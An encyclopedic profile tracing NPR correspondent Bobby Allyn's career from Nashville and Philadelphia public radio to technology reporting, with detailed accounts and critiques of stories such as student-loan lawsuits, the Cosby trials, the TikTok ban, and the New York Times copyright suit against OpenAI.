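# Bobby Allyn's career from local newspapers and public radio to NPR technology correspondent

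## Newspapers, Nashville and Philadelphia, up to 2019

Bobby Allyn is a technology correspondent at NPR, the US public radio network. He works from Los Angeles and covers large technology companies, social media, artificial intelligence, surveillance and lawsuits over technology, according to his biography on Texas Public Radio's *Bobby Allyn* page. Before joining NPR in 2019, he worked for two newspapers and for public radio stations in Nashville and Philadelphia, where he mostly covered courts, police and politics.

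### NPR and its member stations

NPR produces national news and shares it with its member stations, which are independent local public radio stations. They broadcast NPR's programmes alongside their own and send some of their reporters' stories to NPR. Allyn's early national work aired largely on Morning Edition, NPR's weekday morning news programme, and All Things Considered, its late-afternoon one. Consider This, a podcast that covers one news subject per episode, belongs to his later career because it started in 2020.

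Reports from member stations follow a set form on air. For Allyn's *U.S. Government Officials Play Hardball On Student Loan Defaults* (2017), the host, David Greene, gave the background and introduced "Bobby Allyn of member station WHYY". Allyn then told the story with recorded voices and signed off "For NPR News". WHYY kept the copyright on the web versions of such stories, and stations as far away as San Diego and north Texas posted them on their own sites. Sometimes the programme has no finished report, and the host questions the reporter about the news instead.

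### Newspapers and Nashville

Allyn graduated from American University in Washington. He was a staff reporter at The Tennessean, the Nashville daily, and at The Oregonian in Portland. NPR's biographies give no dates for either job and do not make clear which came first.

By the summer of 2014 he was at Nashville Public Radio (WPLN), writing several stories a week on city and state news. In one week that August he covered donations by the governor's family in a contest over three state Supreme Court judges, a petition to let grocery stores sell wine, and a hospital company's $98 million settlement of a fraud case.

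WNYC's *Bobby Allyn* page lists five stories from Nashville that the New York public radio station carried between June and December 2014. The June story was about logging, a dangerous job that few young people want, and the industry's hope that a bill lowering the minimum age would help. In September he reported on a Tennessee family that had invented a new surname for its children and then discovered that state law did not allow it. Later that month he covered riots and breakouts at a youth detention centre in Nashville, along with Missouri's gentler centres, which advocates held up as a model. He returned to the subject in November, when officials were still trying to work out how 32 teenagers had escaped.

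A listener in New York could follow any of these without knowing Tennessee politics. WNYC's list doesn't include the August election stories, which required that knowledge. A station reporter seems to get on the network with a local case that raises a question for people elsewhere.

### The Philadelphia beat

Allyn moved to WHYY, the NPR member station in Philadelphia, in early 2015. On WNYC's list, his last Tennessee story is dated 28 December 2014 and his first Philadelphia story is dated 24 March 2015. That story covered a Justice Department investigation that found the city's police often fired at people and lacked adequate training.

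Allyn's beat was criminal justice. According to WHYY's *Bobby Allyn* page, he covered the federal trial of Chaka Fattah Jr., who was defending himself against fraud and theft charges, in the autumn of 2015. In the spring of 2017 he followed the case of Philadelphia's indicted district attorney, Seth Williams, and reported for WHYY that federal investigators had hidden a video camera to watch Williams before the indictment. That May he covered the primary election to replace Williams. Larry Krasner, a defence lawyer with no experience in government, won the primary and was important to one of Allyn's biggest stories the following year. An older NPR biography, on KUOW's *Bobby Allyn* page, also mentions lighter stories, including some about parking disputes and the last meal at an all-night diner.

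By 2018 he had begun covering national stories outside Philadelphia. That summer WNYC carried his reports on New York's lawsuit against the Trump Foundation and on a shooting at a newspaper in Annapolis, and in November it carried several on the wildfire that destroyed Paradise, California. His biographies do not specify the terms of this work, which was similar to the general assignment job he took at NPR in 2019.

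### Student loans and liens on homes

In spring 2017 Allyn published an investigation into how the federal government pursued people over old student debts, available in full as WHYY's *Amid billions owed in student loans, U.S. taps law firms to recoup*. From 2006 to 2014 the government sued no more than 25 people a year in Philadelphia over student loans, usually with its own lawyers. In 2015 it began using private debt-collection lawyers there, and more than 200 borrowers in the area were sued. The firm it hired, KML Law Group, normally handled foreclosures for mortgage lenders. Federal officials confirmed they had similar arrangements in 19 of the country's 94 district courts but would not call this a change in policy.

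Borrowers typically received a letter notifying them of the suit and asking for a reply within 21 days. Most did not reply, and a judge then entered a default judgment, which acts as a lien on the borrower's house. The owner normally has to pay off the debt before selling or refinancing. The government can also force a sale, though Allyn found no record of it doing so in the Philadelphia area. Adriene McNally, a house cleaner, owed about $6,200 from two loans for beauty schools she had been unable to finish. With decades of interest, the judgment on her home came to $10,641.

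Government officials told Allyn only that they sued borrowers after other methods had failed and looked for those with assets, such as a home. To learn more about how they chose whom to sue, he read dozens of the suits. Nearly all the defendants had taken out small loans in the 1970s or 1980s, and nearly all were working-class. He gave no exact counts and did not say how he picked the cases, so this is his reading of the files, not a statistical result. One defendant told him that the debt belonged to an identity thief.

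WHYY's follow-up, *U.S. recoups $63M in student loans after hiring private debt collection lawyers*, cited Justice Department data showing that $87 million had been collected since 2012, with $63 million, or 72 percent, coming in after the government hired private firms. Documents the station obtained under the Freedom of Information Act showed that the firms' fees were $14.6 million. At about 23 cents for each dollar recovered, the fees alone did not bear out the suspicion Rohit Chopra, a former Education Department official, had voiced in the first article that taxpayers might be paying the lawyers more than the borrowers paid back.

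The follow-up also has a weakness, a figure that appears to conflict with the first article. It reported that the government had recovered $24.8 million from borrowers since 2012 through administrative methods such as taking tax refunds, about a third of everything it recovered from them. The first article reported that the government garnished hundreds of millions of dollars in wages every year. Both can be true only if the smaller figure covers just the Justice Department's share, and the follow-up did not make that clear.

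Morning Edition broadcast Allyn's first national report from the investigation on 9 May 2017. A web version, KERA News' *Can't Pay Your Student Loans?* (2017), followed five days later and reported that more than 3,300 borrowers had been sued nationwide in two years. In June, All Things Considered ran a second report, Allyn's *Federal Officials Turn To Private Law Firms To Chase Student Loan Debtors* (2017), which gave more room to the other side. In it, Harlan Cohen, a lawyer who had represented creditors, argued that the government owes it to taxpayers to enforce loans they have backed.

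Two years later the National Consumer Law Center's *Inequitable Judgments* (2019) criticised the same lawsuits and argued that private firms had allowed the government to sue people it would otherwise have left alone. It offers only limited support for Allyn's reporting, because Joanna Darcus, a lawyer at the centre, had been one of his main sources.

### The Cosby trials

Prosecutors in Montgomery County, outside Philadelphia, charged the comedian Bill Cosby with three counts of aggravated indecent assault against Andrea Constand, a former Temple University employee. She said he had drugged and assaulted her at his home in 2004. Cosby said the encounter was consensual. The case was a national story close to WHYY, an NPR member station, and NPR's biographies of Allyn credit him with helping to lead the network's reporting of both trials. He shared the work at WHYY with Laura Benshoff, and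 the two discussed the second verdict on air in *Cosby guilty on all counts* (2018).

His coverage began well before the jury trial. On 1 February 2016 WNYC carried his preview of a hearing on whether the charges broke an earlier agreement with Cosby. Allyn expected it to be the first of many attempts by the defence to stop the case. The trial judge let the prosecution go on, but in 2021 the Pennsylvania Supreme Court overturned Cosby's conviction because a former district attorney had promised not to charge him.

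Cosby's first trial opened on 5 June 2017. The court banned cameras, and reporters who tweeted from court risked jail, so the public relied on later accounts from people in the room. Jurors deliberated for more than 52 hours over six days without agreeing, and the judge declared a mistrial on 17 June (MPR News, *Cosby judge declares mistrial as jury deadlocks again*, 2017).

Allyn then interviewed one of the jurors, Bobby Dugan, aged 21, who had already spoken to the television programme *Good Morning America*. The interview covered whether testimony from other accusers had swayed the jury, which mattered for the next trial. Prosecutors had called a second woman who said Cosby had drugged and assaulted her, but Dugan said in KPBS's *Pacing, Crying, Frustration* (2017) that her testimony had not weighed heavily with the jury. He did not think more accusers would have produced a verdict. He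 himself had pushed to convict on two of the three counts.

At the retrial in April 2018, prosecutors called five women besides Constand. On 12 April Allyn reported on the testimony of one of them, the former model Janice Dickinson. Two weeks later the new jury convicted Cosby on all three counts. The verdict counts against treating Dugan's view as a forecast, but it does not prove him wrong, since the jurors were different and the #MeToo movement against sexual abuse had begun between the trials. Allyn reported the verdict live from the courthouse in an interview with a host of the public radio programme Here & Now. NPR Illinois' *Cosby Found Guilty In Sexual Assault Retrial* (2018) carried the interview. In September he reported the sentence of three to ten years.

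### The supervised injection site

In early January 2018, Allyn reported that senior Philadelphia officials wanted the city to open the first supervised injection site in the United States, a place where people use their own drugs while medical staff stand by to reverse overdoses. A city task force had recommended exploring the idea the previous May. WHYY's *'Safe-injection site' more likely for Philly, but big hurdles to clear* added news of the push from inside the administration and outlined a plan for a new nonprofit to run the site with money from private donors.

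Allyn learned of the plan from city sources, whom he did not name because they were not authorized to discuss it. He also conducted interviews on the record. Krasner, sworn in as district attorney that week, supported such sites, and the mayor, Jim Kenney, expected to decide soon. The article also listed obstacles, including a doubtful police commissioner, a councilwoman whose district included the likely location, and federal prosecutors, who had already threatened a similar proposal in Vermont.

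On 8 January Allyn explained the idea on the national interview programme Fresh Air, whose host, Terry Gross, said that he "broke the story". That credit came from his own station, WHYY, which produces Fresh Air, but Philadelphia magazine's *How Close Is Philly to Opening the Nation's First Safe Injection Site?* (2018) also relied on his report. The city confirmed the story on 23 January when it announced its support, according to PhillyVoice's *Amid opioid epidemic, Philly officials announce support for safe injection site* (2018).

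In August Allyn interviewed Rod Rosenstein, the deputy attorney general, who became the first senior Justice Department official to comment on the supervised injection sites. In WHYY's *DOJ's Rosenstein*, Rosenstein rejected the idea that having a licensed medical professional present could make a crime lawful, and he told city leaders to expect legal action as soon as a site opened. In October the nonprofit appeared under the name Safehouse. One of its board members, the former governor Ed Rendell, responded to Rosenstein that "they can come and arrest me first" in Allyn's *Philadelphia Plans To Open Medically-Supervised Injection Facility* (2018).

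On 6 February 2019 the government brought a civil suit against Safehouse's plan for a supervised injection site, which Allyn covered in WHYY's *Federal prosecutors sue to stop nation's first planned 'supervised injection site'*. The suit asked a federal judge, Gerald McHugh, to rule on the plan before any site opened. It relied on the 1980s "crack house statute", which makes it illegal to maintain a place for the purpose of making, storing, distributing or using illegal drugs. Safehouse argued that Congress had never meant the law to stop a medical service that saves lives. Alex Kreit, a law professor who had studied the statute, told Allyn that Safehouse faced an "uphill battle", because courts had accepted prosecutions of owners who knew of drug use on their property, even if the place's purpose was not to encourage it.

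McHugh later found the plan legal, and WHYY reported that prosecutors had decided to appeal. An appeals court reversed the ruling in 2021, and settlement talks began the next year but failed. Allyn's first report was right about the nonprofit, the private money and the federal resistance. One of his anonymous sources, who told him that the site was "not a matter of if, but when", was too sure.

### Early stories on technology and privacy

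Technology came up during Allyn's time in Philadelphia, though it was not his beat. In October 2015 the Wall Street Journal reported that Comcast, the cable company based there, was preparing to sell data from its subscribers' set-top boxes, which television networks wanted for measuring audiences and targeting advertising. According to the Journal's article, parts of which Low (2015) reposted on a blog, Comcast had turned down about $100 million from the ratings company Nielsen for exclusive rights.

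WHYY's *Comcast may be selling data from viewers to boost advertising* followed up that scoop, and Allyn credited the newspaper. He added comments from Harold Feld of Public Knowledge, a consumer group, who said that Google and Facebook at least give people something free in return for their data, while Comcast's customers already pay. Feld doubted that many customers would learn of the practice or manage to opt out. A Comcast spokeswoman responded that the company supplied only aggregate, anonymous reports.

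In May 2018, Allyn reported a story for WHYY about ads aimed at people in emergency rooms, *Forget ambulance chasing, personal injury law firms are now waiting for you*. It described how a marketing company draws a digital boundary around a hospital, a technique called geofencing. When a phone crosses the boundary, the advertiser picks up an identifier from wifi, mobile data or an app that uses GPS. That person can then see ads for injury lawyers on several devices for more than a month.

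Bill Kakis, who ran a marketing firm on Long Island, told Allyn that he had recently signed up law firms in the Philadelphia area. Allyn also obtained an email in which Kakis pitched the service to possible clients as "totally legit". The law professor Bill McGeveran explained that HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, binds hospitals, doctors and insurers but not lawyers or their marketers. Another option was state consumer law, which Massachusetts had used the year before against an advertising firm that sent messages from a Christian pregnancy counselling agency to people visiting Planned Parenthood clinics. That case ended in a settlement, so no court had tested the argument on appeal.

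Allyn's story had less evidence that the advertisements were reaching Philadelphia patients than its headline suggested. Kakis would not name the law firms or the hospitals, and the local firms that Allyn contacted did not respond. The patient he quoted had not received such an advertisement and was reacting to the idea. Allyn wrote cautiously that patients "may start noticing" them. The national version, KPBS's *Digital Ambulance Chasers?* (2018), had a blunter headline about law firms sending the advertisements to phones inside emergency rooms. Others who took up the story differed on whether the practice had begun. The ABA Journal's *Law firms hire company to send ads to ER patients' cellphones* referred to firms that "plan to use" the technology, while Privacy International's *Mobile advertising targets Emergency Room patients for personal injury lawyers* listed it as a practice already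 under way and called it legal under HIPAA.

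## General assignment in Washington, then technology in San Francisco, 2019 to 2022

NPR first hired Allyn in 2019 as a general assignment reporter in Washington, covering the day's breaking news rather than a fixed subject. His biographies don't give the month he started. He was still in Philadelphia on 6 February, covering the suit against the city's planned injection site, and by late June WNYC was carrying his national stories almost daily, so he joined NPR between those dates.

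WNYC's lists contain at least 24 of Allyn's stories from 1 to 26 September 2019. On 1 September he covered a mass shooting in west Texas, a baseball pitcher's third no-hitter and the 25 minutes Pope Francis spent stuck in a lift. Six stories followed Hurricane Dorian and its aftermath, including the struggle to get aid to the Bahamas, where floods had destroyed any place to store it. On 26 September he reported that the Trump administration had cut the limit on refugees to 18,000, the lowest since the programme began in 1980. The same day he covered a safety board's finding that Boeing had underestimated how long 737 Max pilots would need to respond to several cockpit warnings at once.

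A reporter working at that speed has little time for original investigation and depends on announcements, rulings and other outlets' reporting. In August, for instance, Allyn relayed the contents of a British government document on Brexit that the Sunday Times had obtained. He turned mainly to politics in the new year, and WNYC carried nine of his stories on President Trump's impeachment trial in the Senate between 24 January and 5 February 2020.

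### Dating the move to San Francisco

Talking Biz News, a trade site about business journalism, announced that Allyn would move to San Francisco "next month" to cover technology. The notice is undated, but his stories suggest that he changed beats between late March and mid-May 2020. Of the 20 stories WNYC lists from 11 to 27 March, only one was about a technology company, and it covered coronavirus cases in Amazon's warehouses. All 20 on WNYC's next available list, from 11 May to 16 June, were about technology or technology companies. KISU, a public radio station in Idaho, lists a few undated stories just before the May ones, including one on Airbnb's pandemic losses.

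Allyn's stories suggest that he changed beats in April or early May 2020, though they don't show when he arrived in San Francisco. An NPR memo that Roush (2025) published in *Ruwitch named NPR tech correspondent* confirms the year, describing Allyn as having "covered tech since 2020".

### Platforms, monopolies and start-ups

Much of the new beat was about what social media companies allowed people to post. Allyn had already reported on this in June 2019, when Reddit, a site made up of user-run forums, restricted The_Donald, a popular pro-Trump forum, over threats of violence against officials in Oregon. A year later he reported that Reddit had shut it down. The forum had nearly 800,000 users, and Reddit accused it of repeatedly breaking rules against harassment, hate speech and content manipulation, according to WHYY's *Reddit bans the_donald*. In all, the company closed about 2,000 forums.

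Antitrust became Allyn's second recurring subject. In October 2020 the Justice Department sued Google over its dominance in search, and two days later Allyn reported on one detail of the case, an agreement with Apple worth up to $12 billion that made Google the default search engine on iPhones. In May 2021 he covered the trial in which Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, challenged the 30 percent commission Apple took on most purchases in its App Store. Epic had to show that Apple was abusing its power to hurt competitors. Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, testified on 21 May, but according to the headline on Allyn's report that day, the most dramatic moment came from the judge. She ruled mostly for Apple that September. In July 2021 more than 30 states sued Google over fees in its own app store. Allyn was still covering the case in December 2023, when WNYC carried his report that Google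 would pay $700 million to settle.

His years in Philadelphia courtrooms were useful here, because a lawsuit can force a secretive company to produce documents and its executives to testify under oath. Court cases also took up a growing share of his work. Three of the 20 stories from his first weeks on the beat were about a lawsuit, a settlement or criminal charges, compared with eight of 20 on each of two later WNYC lists, from autumn 2020 and spring 2021. Those were busy months for technology litigation, so the rise reflects the news as well as his preferences. Several of these stories rested on one side's accusations, which no court had yet tested.

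His reporting on start-ups relied less on courts. In July 2021 he covered WeWork, the office-sharing company that had pushed out its founder and was hoping to go public under a property executive. WeWork went public, then filed for bankruptcy two years later. On 17 February 2022 he reported that critics of Domm Holland, the chief executive of Fast, which sold one-click online checkout, thought investors were overlooking Holland's past in Australia. Fast shut down less than seven weeks later, having raised more than $120 million, according to WNYC.

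Allyn covered AI only occasionally in these years, and generative AI hardly at all. In June 2020 he reported on Robert Williams, a Black man whom Detroit police arrested after facial recognition software wrongly matched his driving licence photo to a suspect. In a complaint described by WNYC, the American Civil Liberties Union called this the first documented false arrest of its kind in the United States. That December Allyn filed five stories on Google's removal of Timnit Gebru, a leading researcher on the ethics of AI. The stories mainly covered how Google treated employees who spoke out, and WNYC's summaries contain little about the technology she studied.

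### The first attempt to ban TikTok

On 22 July 2020 Allyn reported that the Trump administration was considering a ban on TikTok, the video app owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, over national security concerns. Trump signed executive orders against TikTok and the Chinese messaging app WeChat in August, according to KUOW's list of Allyn's stories. In September Trump approved a deal giving Oracle and Walmart a stake in TikTok, and Allyn wrote in an explainer that experts doubted it would change much.

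The dispute moved to court, and Allyn reported it largely through the filings. TikTok's lawyers argued that even a temporary ban could make 90 percent of users quit. The Justice Department called TikTok's owner "a mouthpiece" of the Chinese Communist Party in what Allyn described as the government's fullest explanation so far of the security threat. Both claims were arguments by parties trying to win the case, not independent findings. On 27 September a judge halted the ban hours before it was due to start.

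In October, a court ruling paused another part of the TikTok ban. In December, a federal court in Washington became the second to block it fully, finding that the administration had acted arbitrarily and that Trump had exceeded his emergency economic powers. President Biden revoked the orders in June 2021, but Allyn reported on WNYC that national security experts warned the scrutiny would continue. It did, and he was covering the app again in 2024.

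### The man who sued AOL

In May 2020, days after Twitter first put a fact-checking label on one of Trump's tweets, he signed an order aimed at Section 230, the 1996 law that shields websites from lawsuits over what their users post. Allyn covered the order and the fight over it. A year later, he revisited the court case that had made the law so strong. NPR's *The story of Section 230 goes back to an AOL troll* (2021) centers on an interview with Ken Zeran, who ran a property magazine from his home in Seattle.

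In April 1995, soon after the Oklahoma City bombing killed 168 people, someone used an AOL account to advertise T-shirts joking about the attack. The ad gave Zeran's phone number and told buyers to ask for Ken. Furious strangers called him, at worst about every two minutes. AOL took a day to delete the first post, and more followed. Zeran complained to AOL's lawyers, the FBI and the Secret Service, and he feared that someone would turn up at his house with a gun.

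Zeran sued AOL in 1996, two months after Congress passed Section 230. Lawmakers had worried that a website that removed some harmful posts would count as a publisher and become liable for everything it left up. The new law let companies moderate as they chose and protected them from suits over users' posts, but it was unclear how far the protection went. Zeran's lawyers argued that AOL was liable because it had been too slow to act after he reported the posts. A federal appeals court rejected that argument, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. After that, a company could ignore a complaint about a defamatory post and usually still win in court.

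NPR reviewed federal decisions and found that judges had cited the ruling 350 times, which scholars thought was probably an undercount. Nobody has identified the person who posted the advertisements. Zeran told Allyn he thought he was a random victim, but Eric Goldman, a law professor who has written extensively about the case, could not believe that.

The article is weaker on the law's effects. Allyn wrote that experts "largely agree" the ruling added to online chaos, but neither of the two experts he quoted makes that point in the article. The quotation about chaos comes from Zeran, who lost the case. The article briefly gives the argument of the law's defenders that without it, platforms would censor heavily for fear of being sued.

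NPR reused the article in February 2023, when the Supreme Court heard two cases on Section 230. *The story of Section 230 goes back to an AOL troll* (Allyn, 2023) has a new opening but is otherwise almost unchanged, so it still dates a May 2021 appeals court ruling against Snapchat to "last week". The Supreme Court decided both cases without narrowing the law.

### Gig workers killed on the job

In April 2022 the advocacy group Gig Workers Rising reported that more than 50 people had been killed since 2017 while working for companies such as Uber, Lyft and DoorDash. The Markup's *More than 50 U.S. gig workers murdered on the job* (2022) covered the figure six days before Allyn did. He added to that coverage by following one family and asking what the company owed them.

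Bella Lewis, 26, was driving for Lyft near Dallas in August 2021 when a passenger shot and killed her. Her sister Allyssa told Allyn that the family had paid for the funeral. NPR's *Over 50 gig workers were killed on the job* (2022) explains that gig workers are not employees, so their families do not receive the survivor benefits that employees' families can usually claim. Catherine Fisk, a labour law expert at the University of California, Berkeley, said that Lyft's drivers also sign arbitration agreements, which keep claims such as wrongful death out of court. Lyft sent its insurer, which did not even pay to clean the car because the cost was below the driver's $2,500 deductible.

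In response to Allyn's questions, Lyft said it tried to keep drivers safe and had attempted to reach the family, but Allyssa Lewis said she never heard from the company. Lyft did not say why it had not helped with the funeral.

Gig Workers Rising had collected cases from news reports and online fundraising pages, and counted only killings by passengers or passers-by. Allyn compared its total with federal figures showing 21 deaths among taxi drivers in 2020, but pointed out that those included traffic accidents. Nobody can calculate drivers' risk from the group's total without knowing how many people drive for the apps and for how many hours. The Markup had asked the companies how many of their workers had died this way, and none would say. Gig Workers Rising later counted 80 killings between 2017 and 2022, using court records, police reports and press accounts, according to Fortune (2023).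 The larger total fits the group's warning that its first list was incomplete.

The radio version, Allyn's *Who is responsible when a gig worker, such as an Uber driver* (2022), raised the question of responsibility in its title, but Allyn wrote that it was hard to know what the companies could have done to prevent the deaths. He had much stronger evidence about what happened to one family afterwards.

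### The trial of Elizabeth Holmes

Allyn covered Elizabeth Holmes's fraud trial in San Jose from the beginning, as the host noted in *Theranos founder Elizabeth Holmes has been convicted of fraud* (2022). The trial lasted almost four months. Holmes had founded Theranos at 19 and promised that its machines could test for hundreds of diseases with a few drops of blood from a finger. Investors put in nearly $1 billion. But the company ran most of its tests on altered versions of other manufacturers' machines, and it collapsed in 2018, three years after the Wall Street Journal began exposing it.

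Covering this trial was the closest his technology reporting came to his old beat. Prosecutors called nearly 30 witnesses to show that Holmes had known the machines did not work as promised. She testified for more than 20 hours, blaming laboratory directors for the technology and her former deputy and boyfriend, Ramesh "Sunny" Balwani, for inflated financial forecasts. She also accused Balwani of sexual abuse and said it had clouded her judgment. Legal experts thought this was risky because abuse is not a legal defence to fraud.

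The jury deliberated for more than 50 hours over seven days, and on 3 January 2022 it convicted Holmes on four of 11 counts, all involving investors. Michigan Public's *Elizabeth Holmes verdict* (2022) gives Allyn's breakdown:

| Charges | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Three counts of wire fraud and one of conspiracy, involving investors | Guilty |
| Four counts involving patients | Not guilty |
| Three further counts involving investors | No unanimous verdict |

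Patients had testified about alarming false results. One woman believed she was having a miscarriage when her pregnancy was viable. The jurors still did not find that Holmes had set out to deceive patients. Allyn makes that distinction clear in his article, but he overreaches in stating that she raised all of her nearly $1 billion on "a mountain of lies and coverups", since the jury had agreed on only some of the investor charges.

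Three weeks later he published a story based on a police record that NPR had obtained through a public records request. It showed that a caller named Elizabeth Holmes reported a sexual assault at Stanford University on 5 October 2003, when she was a student there. NPR's *Police document* (2022) establishes that she made a report at the time, long before she had any reason to prepare a defence. It does not establish what happened, and it is not directly relevant to the fraud. In November 2022 the judge sentenced Holmes to more than 11 years in prison.

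### Elon Musk, Twitter and NPR's account

Allyn's coverage of Musk's bid for Twitter began with another lawsuit, which he reported on 12 April 2022. A shareholder claimed that Musk had disclosed his stake in the company 11 days late and saved $143 million by buying more shares before the price rose. Three days later Twitter's board adopted a "poison pill", a plan that makes a takeover much more expensive by letting other shareholders buy stock at a discount if one buyer's stake grows too large. But on 25 April WNYC carried Allyn's report that Twitter had agreed to sell for about $44 billion. The term "hostile take-over", used in his current NPR biography, describes the opening bid better than the deal the board accepted.

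Musk took control of Twitter that October. In April 2023 the company labelled NPR, Allyn's employer, "state-affiliated media", a category it had used for Chinese and Russian government outlets. Allyn emailed Musk and told him that federal support made up about 1 percent of NPR's finances. "Well, then we should fix it," Musk replied, hours after tweeting that the label "seems accurate". A former Twitter executive who had helped design the labels told Allyn that the test was whether a government influenced the reporting, and that NPR did not meet it. Allyn's *Elon Musk says NPR's 'state-affiliated media' label might not have been accurate* (2023) also reports that nearly 40 percent of NPR's income came from corporate sponsors and 31 percent from programme fees paid by local stations. Many of those stations received federal grants too, so the 1 percent figure somewhat understates NPR's federal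 support. The article should have mentioned this, although it does not make NPR state-controlled.

NPR stopped tweeting and did not resume after Musk removed the label. On 2 May, Musk emailed Allyn unprompted to ask whether NPR would start tweeting again or whether Twitter should give the @NPR account to "another company". He said that Twitter recycled dormant account names and would make no exception for NPR. Allyn checked the rules and found that they defined inactivity by whether the owner logged in, not by whether the account posted. He asked Musk if the definition would change soon and got no answer. When he asked who might take over the account, which had nearly 9 million followers, Musk suggested "National Pumpkin Radio". After the story appeared, Musk sent an empty email with the subject line "You suck."

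NPR handled the conflict of interest by having a business editor edit the story, and no NPR executive reviewed it before publication, according to a note in Michigan Public's *Elon Musk threatens to reassign @NPR on Twitter to 'another company'* (2023). The Associated Press report by Grantham-Philips (2023) attributed the threat to NPR, and Poynter's *Oh for crying out loud, now what is Elon Musk up to?* also drew on Allyn's reporting, so neither independently confirms the emails.

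## AI becomes a regular subject, 2023 and 2024

Generative AI, software that produces text, images or speech, became a regular part of Allyn's beat after the San Francisco company OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022. By May 2023 he was hosting a podcast series on AI, which NPR offered only in its app. NPR's *What is AI and how will it change our lives?* (2023) lists six episodes, on what the term means, regulation, creativity, common sense, productivity and the dangers. The creativity episode covered artists who argued that AI models breached copyright law. That August, Allyn had a scoop about OpenAI and a larger copyright dispute.

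### The New York Times considers suing OpenAI

On 16 August 2023 Allyn reported that lawyers for The New York Times were exploring whether to sue OpenAI. The two sides had spent weeks negotiating a licence under which OpenAI would pay to use the newspaper's stories in its products, but the talks had turned hostile. *New York Times considers legal action against OpenAI as copyright tensions swirl* (2023) relied on two people with direct knowledge of the talks, who were not authorised to speak publicly. Neither OpenAI nor the Times would comment. As public evidence of the tension, Allyn cited a June statement by the newspaper's chief executive, Meredith Kopit Levien, that technology companies should pay for articles they had already used to train their models and for those they would use in future.

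The Times believed that OpenAI had copied its articles without permission. It also feared that ChatGPT was becoming a competitor, because people who got a full answer from a chatbot would have little reason to visit the newspaper's site. A version of the article on the website of Boston's public broadcaster, GBH, added that Microsoft was already using ChatGPT in its Bing search engine.

Legal experts expected OpenAI to rely on fair use, a US doctrine that allows people to use copyrighted work without permission for purposes such as criticism, teaching and research. Allyn explained two precedents. In 2015 a federal appeals court allowed Google to scan millions of books for an online library, because the library did not compete with the books. In May 2023 the Supreme Court ruled against the Andy Warhol Foundation over Warhol's portrait of the musician Prince, which he had based on a photograph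 by Lynn Goldsmith. Warhol and Goldsmith had both sold their images to magazines, so the two works served much the same purpose. Competition with the original mattered in both cases, so the newspaper's fear of losing readers was also a legal argument.

A court could award the copyright owner up to $150,000 in damages for each wilful infringement. Allyn incorrectly called these damages fines. Daniel Gervais, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, told him that the total could be "potentially fatal" for a company that had copied millions of works. A judge could also order OpenAI to destroy ChatGPT's dataset and rebuild it from authorised material.

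The technology blog Techdirt ridiculed the possible suit in *NY Times Considering A Potentially Very Dumb Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. It credited Allyn and quoted his account of the talks without disputing it, but objected to the legal theory. Techdirt argued that scanning the web must be fair use, since search engines depend on it, and that summarising someone else's reporting does not infringe copyright. It added that the Times could keep OpenAI out with robots.txt, a file that tells automated programs which pages to leave alone, though this would not have affected articles OpenAI had already collected.

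A better criticism of the scoop is that Allyn did not say which side his sources were on. Leaking a threat to sue can pressure the other party in a negotiation, and most of the article's details reflected the newspaper's view. The article also did not mention that NPR, as a publisher, has an interest in whether AI companies must pay for news.

### The lawsuit and where it stands

The Times sued OpenAI and its biggest backer, Microsoft, on 27 December 2023. Allyn, who had not named Microsoft as a possible target in August, covered the filing in Michigan Public's *'New York Times' sues ChatGPT creator OpenAI, Microsoft, for copyright infringement*. The newspaper wanted billions of dollars in damages and the destruction of datasets containing its work. It also complained that ChatGPT sometimes credited it with reporting it had never published, an issue the August article had not mentioned. Allyn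 recalled his August scoop in slightly stronger terms, writing that the Times had been "threatening" a suit, where he had first reported that its lawyers were "exploring" one.

On 3 January 2024 Mary Louise Kelly, a host of All Things Considered, interviewed Allyn about the growing number of lawsuits against OpenAI. In *Artificial intelligence faces more legal challenges*, he reduced fair use to two questions: whether ChatGPT turns the original work into something new, and whether the result competes with it. He described a more serious remedy than he had in August, the destruction of any OpenAI models that used Times articles. Destroying only the dataset would leave ChatGPT running, because a trained model can work without the text it was trained on.

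Ed Klaris, a former general counsel of The New Yorker and the only outside expert in the interview, said that anyone claiming fair use has to add some commentary or perspective. But Google had won its case over scanned books without adding any. Allyn had explained that precedent in August but left it out of the interview, so listeners heard a stronger case against OpenAI than his earlier article supported. He expected the courts to take a long time and thought the Supreme Court would probably have to settle the matter.

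By 2 November 2026 the federal judge in New York had not ruled on fair use. The US government had sided with the companies, telling the court that training AI on copyrighted text should not expose developers to broad liability, according to Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*. The Times and the other news organisations in the case asked the judge to reject that defence, Law360 reported in *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments*.

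The publishers now assert rights in 10.8 million works, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*. At $150,000 each, damages would total $1.62 trillion. A court is unlikely to award anything close to that, but a small fraction of it would confirm Gervais's warning. Rijo also describes a Wikimedia Foundation brief that supports neither side. The foundation, which runs Wikipedia, thinks training ChatGPT's models was probably fair use, but fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably is not. If the judge agrees, the newspaper could lose on the copying of its archive and still win on the competition it feared in 2023.

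### GPT-4o and its voice

Allyn's next big story about OpenAI grew out of routine coverage of its products. In February 2024, WNYC carried his report on AI agents, programs that do everyday tasks for their users. On 8 May, it carried his report on OpenAI's review of its rules on sexual content, in which the company was exploring how to produce AI erotica "responsibly".

Five days later OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4o, a model that turned ChatGPT into a voice assistant that could laugh, sing and interpret facial expressions. Many listeners thought one of its voices, "Sky", sounded like the actress Scarlett Johansson in *Her*, a 2013 film about a man who falls in love with his computer's operating system. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called it his favourite film, and he posted the single word "her" on X, formerly Twitter, on the day of the demonstration.

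Allyn interviewed Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, that week. Murati denied that the company had modelled any voice on the film and said she had to look up what Johansson sounded like. For *OpenAI's new ChatGPT talks and sings. But how human is it?* (2024), broadcast on 17 May, Allyn spoke to Visar Berisha, an Arizona State University professor who studies speech technology. Both interviews took place before Johansson commented publicly.

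### Scarlett Johansson's statement

Just before midnight in California on Sunday 19 May, OpenAI announced that it was pausing its Sky voice while it answered questions about how it had chosen ChatGPT's voices. On Monday Allyn published Johansson's account. She said Altman had asked her the previous September to voice ChatGPT because he thought her voice would comfort people who were uneasy about AI, and she had declined. Two days before the demo, he contacted her agent and asked her to reconsider, but OpenAI released it before they could talk.

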